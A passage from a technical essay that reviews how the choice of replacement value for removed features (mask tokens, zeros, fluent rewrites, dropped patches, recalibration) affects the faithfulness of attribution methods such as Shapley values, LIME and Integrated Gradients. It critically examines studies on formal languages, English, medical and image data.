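|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention mask | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Rewriting by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting by Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Rewriting by GPT-J-6B | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

The mask token is one of the two best choices for BERT and RoBERTa, but here it is almost always out-of-distribution. Deletion is usually the least disruptive of the four simple rules, but its result depends heavily on which words the attribution method selects.

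For the fine-tuned version, at most 2.3% of the altered sentences were out-of-distribution under any rule. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. But they also mention that fine-tuning may have eroded the model's general knowledge of normal language. If so, the model would no longer recognise strange text, and the low percentages would show that the measurement had stopped working for this version.

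The last three rows of the table come from a different approach, fluent counterfactual replacement. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the important words so that the sentence stays natural but the classification changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train the editor by hiding between 5% and 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and having it restore the originals, given the label. They then test an attribution method in these steps:

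1. Hide the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the label that the model ranked second.
3. Run the explained model on the editor's sentence.
4. If the label hasn't changed, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor needs to change, the more faithful the attribution is supposed to be. For "The film was not good", a good method would rank "not" first, and the editor could replace that one word to get "The film was really good".

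Gradient norms, which use only the size of each token's gradient, needed to hide an average of 33.5% of the tokens on SST-2 with the fine-tuned Gemma and the smallest editor, compared with 44.6% for random scores. KernelSHAP needed 44.1% and Integrated Gradients 45.7%, so neither was clearly better than chance. Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline and only five steps along the path, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues settled on 300, so a rough calculation may partly explain its poor result. With the instruction-trained Gemma, no method consistently beat random scores on AG-News, a dataset of news articles in four categories.

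For the instruction-trained version, the attribution methods ranked similarly under all three editors, while their rankings under the four simple rules agreed poorly. This favours the editors, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three on the same task, so the editors may share biases.

One such bias comes from the editor's instructions. An ordinary baseline should remove information, but the editor adds evidence for another label. The test can therefore reward an attribution method for picking a position where a new word changes the output, even if the original word there hardly mattered. Suppose a method wrongly ranks "The" first in "The film was good". The editor can write "No film was good", which may well change the label, and the method then gets full credit for a word that the classifier probably ignored.

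*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses fluent replacements to compute the scores rather than to test them. The method explains why a language model predicted a particular next token. In one example, the prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,", and the model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent starts with random scores and replaces a random 30% of the prompt's tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa. If "Nashville" becomes less likely, the scores of the replaced tokens go up and the others go down. ReAGent repeats this until RoBERTa can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and "Nashville" remains among the model's top three predictions.

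ReAGent never feeds a mask token to the model it explains, and it needs no access to that model's internal workings. Zhao and Shan tested it with six models and three kinds of text, and it beat seven other methods in more than half of the comparisons.

They also tried replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary, or with random words of the same part of speech, and report that both performed poorly. Their figures are more mixed. Random words had the best comprehensiveness score for all six models, while RoBERTa's words had the best sufficiency score for only one. RoBERTa's clear advantage is speed. Its words needed between 108 and 364 steps on average, compared with about 3,100 to 4,900 for random words.

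Even these figures don't show which replacement is more faithful. The many extra steps may have made the scores based on random words more precise. And the tests remove information by setting parts of each token's embedding to zero, which is no more natural for a next-word model than a random word.

### Removing part of a prompt

Users of commercial language models often cannot change embeddings or attention, so they have to edit the prompt. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, compute Shapley values by leaving out parts of the prompt. In their example, the prompt lists a patient's symptoms, each treated as a feature, and asks for the most likely disease. To evaluate a subset of symptoms, they list only those symptoms, run OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, and measure how similar its answer is to the answer for the full list. Their reference for no features is an empty string, which a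 language model can process like any other input.

Deleting an item from a list leaves the prompt grammatical, so it disrupts the prompt much less than deleting "not" from a sentence. But it is ambiguous in the same way as a zero for a customer's savings. Without "fever", the list could mean either that nobody took the patient's temperature or that the patient has no fever. A doctor would treat these cases differently, and the model may respond as if the shorter list were complete.

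The model's answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. With two features, v({1}) appears once in the formula for φ₁ and once, with the opposite sign, in the formula for φ₂. If one run gives a similarity of 0.7 for the first formula and another gives 0.6 for the second, the two values don't cancel, and the total of the Shapley values is off by half the difference, or 0.05.

Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing and reusing the result for each subset. With ten symptoms, this also cuts the runs from 10,240 to 1,024. The scores then add up exactly, but each still depends on a single random answer per subset. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but requires more runs.

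Other systems remove words as part of how they work. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, explain systems that classify a text by a vote. Such a system keeps a random group of k words, replaces the rest with a special value, such as the mask token, and records the label that an ordinary classifier gives. It repeats this with many random groups and returns the most common label. Some developers use this as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training, because an attacker's few carefully chosen words are missing from most of the groups.

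EnsembleSHAP reuses these votes, so it needs almost no extra computation. For a text of d words, the score of word i is

αᵢ = (1/d) × the share of groups containing word i that voted for the final label

The scores add up to the share of all groups that voted for that label. Unlike Shapley values, they are never negative, and a word the classifier ignores still gets a positive score. If a text has 20 words and 80% of the groups vote "harmful", the average score is 0.8 / 20 = 0.04, and an irrelevant word scores close to that. Only the differences between scores are informative. Wang and Jia accept this because users mostly care about how words rank.

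The voting system already fixes the baseline here, so the person explaining the prediction doesn't have to choose one. Masked texts may still be unusual for the classifier inside the system, but its responses to them determine the final label, so a faithful explanation has to include those responses. However, the scores apply only to the vote. The same classifier could rely on quite different words when it reads the whole prompt.

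## Does a baseline that works on a formal language also work on English?

Strings in a formal language follow exact rules, so they provide text tasks with a known answer. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to tell valid strings from corrupted ones and checked explanations of the networks against the rules. They then ran a similar test on English with RoBERTa. Both tests included three of the same baselines, and their ranking on English was the reverse of their ranking on strings of brackets.

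### What a perfect network must have learned

The small networks classified every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can only do this by using the rules, since any shortcut would fail on some strings. So if the rules connect two symbols, a faithful explanation should show a strong connection between them.

Scores for single symbols can't show this. In the string "([])" every bracket matters, and an explanation has to reveal which bracket closes which. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore score pairs. Their simplest method, group ablation, removes two features at once:

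v(N) − v(N∖{i, j})

The Shapley interaction index instead measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. For a set S of other features, it calculates

[ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ] − [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the effect of restoring i when j is present, minus its effect when j is absent. The index averages this quantity over all sets S, weighting each by |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. A variant called the Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to small sets, where most of the input is baseline.

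They also tested Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice to score pairs of features, and Archipelago, which keeps a group of features and replaces the rest. All of these methods need a baseline.

### The average relative rank

Jumelet and Zuidema grade an explanation by ranking, for each symbol, all the others by how strongly they interact with it. They score the correct partner's position from 0 for last place to 1 for first, then average over all symbols to get the average relative rank. Random interaction scores give about 0.5.

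Suppose a method returns these interactions for "([])":

| | ( | [ | ] | ) | Place of the correct partner | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | First | 1 |
| [ | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | First | 1 |
| ] | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | Second of three | 0.5 |
| ) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | First | 1 |

The average is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Only the order matters, so a partner that leads by 0.001 counts as much as one that leads by 0.5.

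### Two identical symbols

The simplest language uses the letters a, b and c. A string is valid if its first two letters are the same. Changing one of those two letters corrupts it, so "aabcb" might become "cabcb". The network is an LSTM, which reads a string one symbol at a time, and it has a single layer of 20 units. Transformers gave similar results.

Only the interaction between the first two letters matters. The table shows the average relative rank for a zero baseline and for baselines drawn from valid or corrupted strings.

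| Method | Zero | Valid strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

With a baseline of zeros, no method found the right pair every time. The plain Hessian, which uses no baseline and measures how the gradient for one feature changes with another, scored 0.93, higher than any method with the zero baseline. With sampled strings as the baseline, the two Shapley methods found the right pair every time, but the others did so only with the right kind of string.

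We can see why with group ablation. If we replace the first two letters of "aabcb" with the first two letters of another valid string, such as "cc", the result is still valid, but it usually isn't if we replace only one of them. The correct pair therefore stands out. If we instead replace both letters with "ca" from a corrupted string, the result breaks the rule. Replacing just one letter usually breaks it too, so the correct pair no longer stands out.

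### Matching brackets

The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Jumelet and Zuidema used 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets. They corrupted strings by changing one bracket into any other.

This language allows a fixed baseline that swaps each bracket for the other type, so the baseline for "([])" is "[()]". The table compares this baseline with zeros and with three baselines drawn from the data.

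| Method | Zero | Bracket swap | Product-of-marginals | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |

Shapley interactions scored little better than chance with the zero baseline and perfectly with the bracket swap. Data-based baselines did better the more of the language's structure they preserved. Archipelago scored no higher than 0.554 with any baseline.

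The swap works because changing both brackets in a matching pair to another type keeps the string valid, but changing only one breaks it. For a network that returns 1 for valid strings and 0 for all others, the Shapley interaction in "([])" is 4/3 for each matching pair and 1/3 for every other pair, so each bracket's correct partner always ranks first.

With a zero baseline, the same network receives strings with gaps, and the rules don't define whether such strings are valid. If the network rejects every string with a gap, v is 1 for the full string and 0 for everything else, and all pairs get the same interaction of 1/3. If it accepts any string whose gaps could be filled correctly, v is always 1, because the original brackets would fill them, and all interactions are 0. Every pair ties under both of these natural readings of a gap, so any ranking the zero baseline produces must come from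 how the real network happens to respond to zeros, which training on complete strings did little to determine.

The conditional baseline could have the same problem. If it always filled the gaps to make a valid string, the network would accept every string and v would again always be 1. The baseline's score of 0.989 therefore probably depends on some of the filled-in strings being invalid, either because the data included corrupted strings or because the replacements didn't match the kept brackets exactly.

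### Did the network have to learn nesting?

Perfect accuracy on these strings proves less than Jumelet and Zuidema claim. A valid string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and changing any one bracket into a different one makes at least one of these pairs unequal. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by counting brackets, without learning anything about nesting.

The bracket-swap results suggest that this network learned nesting. Swapping the first two brackets of "([])" gives "[(])", where the counts still match but the nesting is wrong. A network that only counted would accept the swapped string as readily as the original. Such a network could hardly have ranked the correct partner first in every string, as this one did with group ablation.

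The formula for group ablation measures a drop in output, and with the swap, the drop is smallest for matching brackets. Ranking the largest drop first would have put the correct partner last. To get that perfect score, Jumelet and Zuidema must therefore have ranked the smallest drop first, or tracked the probability that the string was corrupted, which has the same effect.

### Palindromes

A third language consists of palindromes whose second half is in capitals, such as "abBA". The fixed baseline swaps in other letters but keeps the string a palindrome, as in "cdDC".

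| Method | Zero | Letter replacement | Product-of-marginals | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.450 | 0.980 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.472 | 0.933 | 0.804 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.472 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Zeros were again the worst baseline, scoring slightly below chance. But the specially designed baseline no longer came first, and for group ablation the marginal baseline beat the conditional one. The best baseline can therefore change even from one small formal language to another.

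### The same test on English sentences

For English, Jumelet and Zuidema used CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or not. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the labels and explained its predictions for sentences of up to 14 tokens. This limit meant each sentence had at most 16,384 token subsets, so they could compute Shapley interactions exactly.

English has no rulebook to check these explanations against, so the evaluation used dependency parses from an automatic parser. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed" and the parent of the first "the" is "sugar". The average relative rank now measures how high each word's parent ranks among the words it interacts with.

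| Method | Zero | Padding token | Product-of-marginals | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Group ablation with the padding token scored highest, at 0.757. The other three methods worked best with a baseline of zeros, which had done badly on every formal language.

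Both the bracket and the English tests include the zero, product-of-marginals and marginal baselines. For group ablation and both Shapley methods, the marginal baseline ranked first on brackets, product-of-marginals second and zero last. On English, the order was reversed. Some of the gaps on English are small, and Jumelet and Zuidema give no margins of error, but the reversal is the same for all three methods.

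The bracket swap has no evident counterpart in English. We would need a replacement that keeps the sentence grammatical when a word and its parent change together, and makes it ungrammatical when only one changes. This is possible for some pairs. "The cat sleeps" can become "The cats sleep", while "The cats sleeps" is wrong. But "the" has no plural form, and neither does "old" in "the old cat", so this doesn't work for every word.

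### Is zero a neutral value for RoBERTa?

Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zero is a better neutral value in RoBERTa's embedding space than in the small networks. They infer this from the scores that it is meant to explain, so the suggestion needs separate evidence. Aghababaei and colleagues found that zeros were the most neutral baseline for most text lengths, but they tested a RoBERTa-based model fine-tuned for a different task.

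Neutrality also can't fully explain which baseline works better. On the same RoBERTa model, padding did better than zeros with group ablation but worse with the Shapley interaction index. If zero were simply the more neutral value, it should have done better with both methods.

Whether the model was trained on a replacement doesn't explain the difference either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that developers have trained the model on the altered inputs or explicitly prepared it for them. Replacing whole words with zeros fails this requirement for both RoBERTa and the bracket network, yet zeros did much better in one than in the other.

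### Random words damage a sentence more than random brackets

The poor results for the sampled baselines are easier to explain. Jumelet and Zuidema drew the English replacement words from simple counts over 100,000 sentences from Google Books, and a random English word rarely fits the gap. With only four kinds of bracket, by contrast, a random draw often restores the original bracket or produces another valid string.

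Replacing any two words of "I mixed the sugar into the butter" with random ones nearly always makes the sentence unacceptable, whether or not one word was the parent of the other. Group ablation then gives almost every pair the same score, which is consistent with its results of 0.518 and 0.491. The Shapley methods compare many subsets for each pair, and their results fell less.

Under this explanation, the scores are low because the replacements are poor, not because the text is English. A better sampler might score much higher, so these results don't show that drawing replacements from data is wrong for language.

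### Should the model follow the parse?

A more basic problem is that RoBERTa may not judge sentences by their dependency parses. CoLA includes errors of meaning and word form as well as syntax, and no single diagram covers all of them. In "Mary saw himself", the error is the mismatch between "Mary" and "himself", so a faithful explanation might report a strong interaction between these two words. But in the parse, both words depend on "saw", so the explanation would score lower even if it correctly reported what the model used.

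The argument that a perfect network must know the rules doesn't apply to RoBERTa, which scored 69.7 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect. The agreement between explanation and parse was also only weakly correlated (0.14) with the model's predictions of acceptability.

*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) used a masked language model to measure how strongly words depend on each other. The strongest links matched dependency parses much better than random trees did, but they deviated from the parses for some relations, such as those involving numbers and words like "and". A parse is therefore a reasonable guess about what such a model has learned, but too unreliable to use as ground truth.

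The distance between words also complicates the scores. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured Shapley-Taylor interactions in BERT and GPT-2, replacing words with the padding token. In both models, words close together interacted more strongly, and distance affected interaction strength more than any other factor they examined. Among pairs the same distance apart in the sentence, those closer together in the parse still interacted more strongly, especially in BERT. BERT also showed stronger interactions within idioms such as "break a leg", which a parse treats like any other phrase.

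English words often stand next to their parents, so an explanation can score well on CoLA by favouring neighbours. Consider a ranking that uses no model at all and simply puts nearer words first. For "I mixed the sugar into the butter", with ties shared equally, the relative ranks are:

| Word | Parent | Distance | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1 | 1.0 |
| the | sugar | 1 | 0.9 |
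| sugar | mixed | 2 | 0.5 |
| into | mixed | 3 | 0.2 |
| the | butter | 1 | 0.9 |
| butter | into | 2 | 0.8 |

The average is about 0.72, and calculating it doesn't require running RoBERTa. Group ablation with padding scored higher on this sentence, at 0.93, but Jumelet and Zuidema chose the sentence as an example of a high score. The overall scores of 0.70 to 0.76 are well above the chance level of 0.5, but may be no higher than distance alone would give. Singhvi and colleagues used only one replacement, so their results can't show whether some baselines favour neighbours more than others.

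Scores were also lower for longer sentences, with a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation with padding. Agreement with the parse seems to weaken as sentences get longer, perhaps because more words are far from their parents. Jumelet and Zuidema call the lower scores unsurprising because a word's parent has more competitors, but the relative rank already allows for the number of competitors, and random scores average about 0.5 at any length.

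### Two readings of the result

Jumelet and Zuidema leave open two explanations for the marginal baseline's lower score on English. Success on formal languages may not predict success on English, or it may, and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than they expected. In that second case, the marginal baseline could be as faithful on English as it was on brackets, and it would have scored lower because dependency structure was the wrong standard to judge it by.

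I find it hard to choose between these readings on this evidence. The bracket test measures faithfulness fairly well because we have good reason to think the network uses the nesting rules. The CoLA test measures agreement with what linguists would expect, which is closer to plausibility. The reversal therefore undermines any claim that zeros are always a poor baseline, but it doesn't show that they give faithful explanations of RoBERTa.

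The comparison also has important gaps. Jumelet and Zuidema didn't try the conditional baseline on CoLA, though it was the best general-purpose choice for brackets. They suggest using a masked language model to supply the replacement words. They didn't try the mask token either, although RoBERTa had learned to handle it before fine-tuning. Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), includes the same experiments and adds deletion to the list of ways to remove a word, but reports no scores for it.

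The CoLA experiments didn't test mask tokens, which matters because researchers still use them for this kind of analysis. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) both study interactions in large language models by masking words. Both argue, in nearly identical language, that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input out-of-distribution. This may hold for a model like RoBERTa, but it didn't hold for the instruction-trained Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested. The CoLA results can't settle the question, also because they cover only one small masked language model.

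### Artificial text that is closer to English

A better test would use text that is almost as complex as English but follows known rules. Jumelet's thesis is a step toward such a test. He and Zuidema derived a grammar with about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences and used it to generate 7.5million new sentences. The grammar assigns a probability to every rule, so they could calculate how well a perfect model would predict each word.

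They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between. For predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides, the best possible perplexity was 63.9, and their best model reached 71.1. For predicting the next word, the best possible was 183.1, and their best model reached 192.8. These models came close to the grammar but didn't match it, so we can't assume that they follow every rule. That assumption is more reasonable for the small networks.

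The artificial text also lost some of the regularities of English. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained and tested models with the same architectures on the original sentences, the perplexities were only 41.1 and 115.0, which means that real English contains more clues to a missing word. A conditional baseline relies on such clues, so its results might differ between the artificial text and English.

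Jumelet hasn't yet tested interactions or baselines on these models. He proposes to do so while varying the complexity of the grammar, to see how faithfulness changes as models learn the rules less perfectly. He also writes that focusing on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal", and thinks methods that examine a model's internal components may suffer less from the faithfulness problems he found.

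## Can the model be made to handle missing features?

Developers can train the model to handle a given replacement for missing features instead of searching for one that already suits it. If a classifier's training data includes thousands of black patches or mask tokens, they become ordinary inputs, and it matters less whether they look like real data.

### Predictions that follow the holes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions that replacement values cause. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked some of them out. ResNet-50 then increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle. It labelled one flatworm a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles. The predictions changed quickly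 even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone, they had little to do with the photograph.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the shift with a single number. Let pₖ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ the share after random features have been removed. Then

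missingness bias = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ), summed over the classes

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two sets of shares match. Suppose a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 10% "tumour" and 90% "healthy" when patches are blacked out. The bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37.

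### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a token that includes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues could therefore drop the tokens of removed patches instead of filling the patches with a colour. A small vision transformer, ViT-S, mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, it tended to be a related class. Blacked-out patches also disturbed ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, so part of the improvement came from the transformer itself. Dropping the tokens further reduced the bias caused by missing patches.

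They then computed LIME explanations with eight different replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches under any two colours agreed little more than randomly chosen patches would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens doesn't involve a colour.

In a more informative deletion test, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 changed its predictions no faster than removing random ones. For ViT-S, removing patches according to the model's own explanations changed predictions fastest, ahead of using explanations from a second ViT-S trained with a different random seed. Using ResNet-50's explanations had little effect on ViT-S's predictions, so the ViT-S explanations seem to capture something specific to that model. The test still favored them somewhat, because it removed patches in the same way as LIME.

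Jain and colleagues also trained both models with a random half of the patches removed from each image. ResNet-50 then became much steadier, and the deletion test could distinguish its explanations from random ones. ViT-S hardly changed, so they conclude that vision transformers don't need this extra training.

### Fine-tuning on masked text

For text, Hase and colleagues found that the differences between removal rules almost disappeared once they trained classifiers on inputs with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) base a method for testing explanations on this idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each training batch intact. In each text in the other half, they replace a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, with mask tokens.

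Tests of this approach covered 16 classification datasets, including film reviews, yes-or-no questions, pairs of possible paraphrases and medical records. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall on average, but training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial reasoning tasks.

When every word is masked, a model can do little better than always choosing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but matched it after masked fine-tuning. To check whether masked inputs were out of distribution, Madsen and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. They acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the inputs are in distribution for the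 model.

The test masks the highest-ranked 10% of tokens, recomputes the attribution scores, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. The faithfulness score is the area between the accuracy curve for this masking and the curve for random masking. The table gives this area in percentage points for film reviews (SST-2) and an artificial reasoning task (bAbI-2). "Signed" scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

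| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × Input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful, but their scores support this less clearly than the conclusion implies. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that scores best on the test, and leave-one-out uses the same baseline as the test, an advantage that masked fine-tuning doesn't remove. Without the signs of the attributions, leave-one-out's score on SST-2 drops to 16.6, only slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients at 13.7.

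Masked fine-tuning also changes which features the model relies on. Suppose two yes-or-no features, a and b, always equal each other and the label. A model that uses only a is right on every complete input, and with a marginal baseline a scores ½ and b scores 0. During masked fine-tuning, this model's accuracy falls to chance whenever a is hidden, but it can avoid those errors when b is visible by learning to use b as well. Its output for the correct label is then ½ with both features masked and 1 otherwise, so a and b score ¼ each.

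The best prediction for a masked input is the conditional v(S) of an accurate model. Fine-tuning on masked inputs therefore moves the explanation towards the conditional baseline, even though a fixed token replaces the missing features.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues think that retraining is often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for m classes, the corrected logits are

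R(z) = Wz + b

W is an m × m grid of weights and b is a list of m constants, so a model with four classes needs only 20 numbers. To find them, MCal takes complete inputs x, removes random features to get x′, and minimises the average of

−ln(corrected probability, on x′, of the class that the original model predicts for x)

The correction thus learns to recover the model's own prediction from the damaged input, without true labels. The loss is convex in W and b, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Because the bias depends on how many features are missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of removal, such as 10% or 20% of the features.

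They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and XGBoost, a tree-based model like LightGBM, for tables. They replaced removed features with black patches in images, a placeholder string in text, and column means in tables. The table shows the missingness bias, so lower is better. "Built-in handling" means attention masks for images and text, and XGBoost's own treatment of missing values for tables.

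| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
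| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal beat retraining on seven datasets, but on the brain scans retraining left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal. The comparison favours MCal, because its results are averaged over corrections that each specialise in one level of removal, while a single retrained model had to handle all levels. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with only one correction typically does worse than retraining.

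Built-in handling of missing features made the bias worse on three datasets, and more than doubled it on two of the tabular datasets. XGBoost sends a missing value down a default branch at each split. If the training data had no missing values, XGBoost could not learn which branch was the better default, which may explain the poor results. Attention masks also helped much less on these medical images than dropping tokens did on ImageNet, but the main ImageNet comparison was with ResNet-50, whereas the uncorrected model for the medical images is already a transformer.

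### Do matching class frequencies make an explanation faithful?

The missingness bias can fall to zero without any change in the attributions. Suppose a model's log odds for "tumour" are 4 on every scan with a tumour and −4 on every healthy one. With half the patches removed, these log odds fall to −1 and −6, so the model calls every scan healthy. If the two kinds of scan are equally common, the bias is ln 2, or about 0.69.

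Adding 2 to all the log odds gives the complete scans 6 and −2 and the damaged ones 1 and −4, so every prediction is now right. The bias is zero, but removing the patches still lowers the log odds of a tumour scan by 5. Shapley values on this scale depend only on such differences, so adding the same constant everywhere doesn't change them or make them more faithful to the model.

Zero bias isn't always the right target either. If 60% of patients are healthy and every feature is missing, the most accurate prediction is "healthy" for everyone. This gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, whereas guessing "healthy" at random 60% of the time would give zero. Madsen and colleagues consider a model to handle masking properly if its accuracy on fully masked text matches that of always guessing the most common class.

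Sridhar and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They computed LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model with and without a single MCal correction, and measured sufficiency, the drop in predicted probability when only the top-ranked features are kept. The drop was smaller with MCal, which they interpret as a sign of more accurate importance scores.

But the correction changes both the explanation and the model used to test it. MCal is trained to keep the original class after random removals, so the drop measured by sufficiency could shrink for any ranking, including a random one. This could also explain why comprehensiveness, the drop when the top-ranked features are removed, fell. Sridhar and colleagues count that fall as a sign of a more robust model, but a faithful ranking should make the drop large. Testing random rankings on the corrected model would show how much of the gain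 in sufficiency comes from better explanations.

### Correcting confidence instead of class frequencies

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study a different fault, poor calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A model may be calibrated on complete inputs but far too confident when features are missing.

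Their main theorem concerns the importance of a feature set S over a whole dataset, defined as how much keeping S reduces the model's average loss compared with removing everything. With a fixed baseline and the usual loss for classifiers,

importance of S = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output on the baseline alone is from the true class frequencies, and it is the same for every S. The information term measures how much information the model's output contains about the label when only S remains. Two feature sets that carry the same information can therefore differ in importance just because the model is more overconfident with one of them.

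They also prove a bound for explanations of single predictions, but it is too loose to be useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). At 95% confidence, the second term is about 4.9, but the mean squared difference can never exceed 4, because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

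ReCalX reduces calibration error when features are missing by dividing the model's logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX groups inputs into ranges by the share of features removed and learns a separate temperature for each range. With black patches, it cut the largest calibration error of ResNet-50 from 0.418 to 0.013 and that of a vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.008. A single temperature learned on complete images raised the transformer's error to 0.306.

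ReCalX divides all the logits by the same positive number, which never changes which class scores highest, so it cannot reduce missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues define it. If the damaged model classifies a scan as healthy, it will still do so after ReCalX, but with a different probability.

Decker and colleagues tested the resulting importance rankings by removing the top features and retraining. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it, and other tabular datasets showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the top-ranked features matter for the task but, as with ROAR, weaker evidence of what the original network used.

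### Which model does the explanation describe?

All of these methods except dropping tokens explain a model that differs from the original. If a bank has already refused a loan, an explanation of a newly fine-tuned network may not give the reason for the refusal. Jain and colleagues object to retraining on these grounds, and they consider the ability to explain the original model directly an advantage of vision transformers.

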